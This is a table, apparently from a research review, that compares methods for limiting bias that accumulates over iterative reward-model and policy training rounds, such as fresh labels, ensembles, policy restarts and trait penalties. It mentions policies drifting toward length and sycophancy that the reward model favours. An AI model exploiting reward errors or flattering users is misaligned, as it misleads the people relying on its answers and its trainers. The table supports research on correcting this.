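| Lever | What it acts on | Source of bias it helps with | Cost | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels each round | The reward model's accuracy on current answers | Error; slowly, traits that accompany quality | Labelling | Four rounds in Wolf and colleagues, five in Hahm and colleagues; simulated labellers in both |
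| Keeping all comparisons | The amount of data behind the reward model | Error | More computing time each round | Four rounds, usually eight seeds, no single trait measured |
| Combining reward models | Errors that differ between models | Error | Extra memory and computing time if all models score each answer | Little benefit with the smallest reward models; one weight-averaged design failed on the keyword |
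| Restarting the policy | Habits inherited from earlier rounds | Error; accumulated taste if the original reference is also kept | Discards earlier progress | Best in Wolf and colleagues; also stopped most trait growth in Roe and colleagues' DPO chains |
| Interpolating the policy | Part of the inherited habit | Error, if the last round did not go badly wrong | One more setting to tune | Four rounds; did not rescue the worst runs |
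| Original reference policy, alone or as a second penalty | Pressure that builds up over rounds | Error and taste, but not the first round's shift | May limit useful learning | Clear in theory; experiments on quality conflict |
| Shorter rounds | How far an error can push the policy before correction | Error | More labelling sessions and more training runs | Better overall performance; no test on a particular trait |
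| Replaying old comparisons | Drift caused by a model's own rankings | Error in self-generated labels | Needs a good older dataset | Two rounds in DICE; length did not fall without a separate correction |
| Reweighting old labels | The reward model's fit to current answers | Error from a reward model too simple to fit everywhere | Repeated refitting, no new labels | Several small models; much of the gain came from the moving reference |
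| Filtering reused outputs | Examples that pass a habit to the next model | Any, if the trait is easy to detect | Can remove useful data | Works for length; largely failed for sycophancy |
| Penalising the trait | The reward gap itself | Any, including taste, if the trait is known | Can worsen other traits | Three rounds for length; mostly single rounds for other traits |
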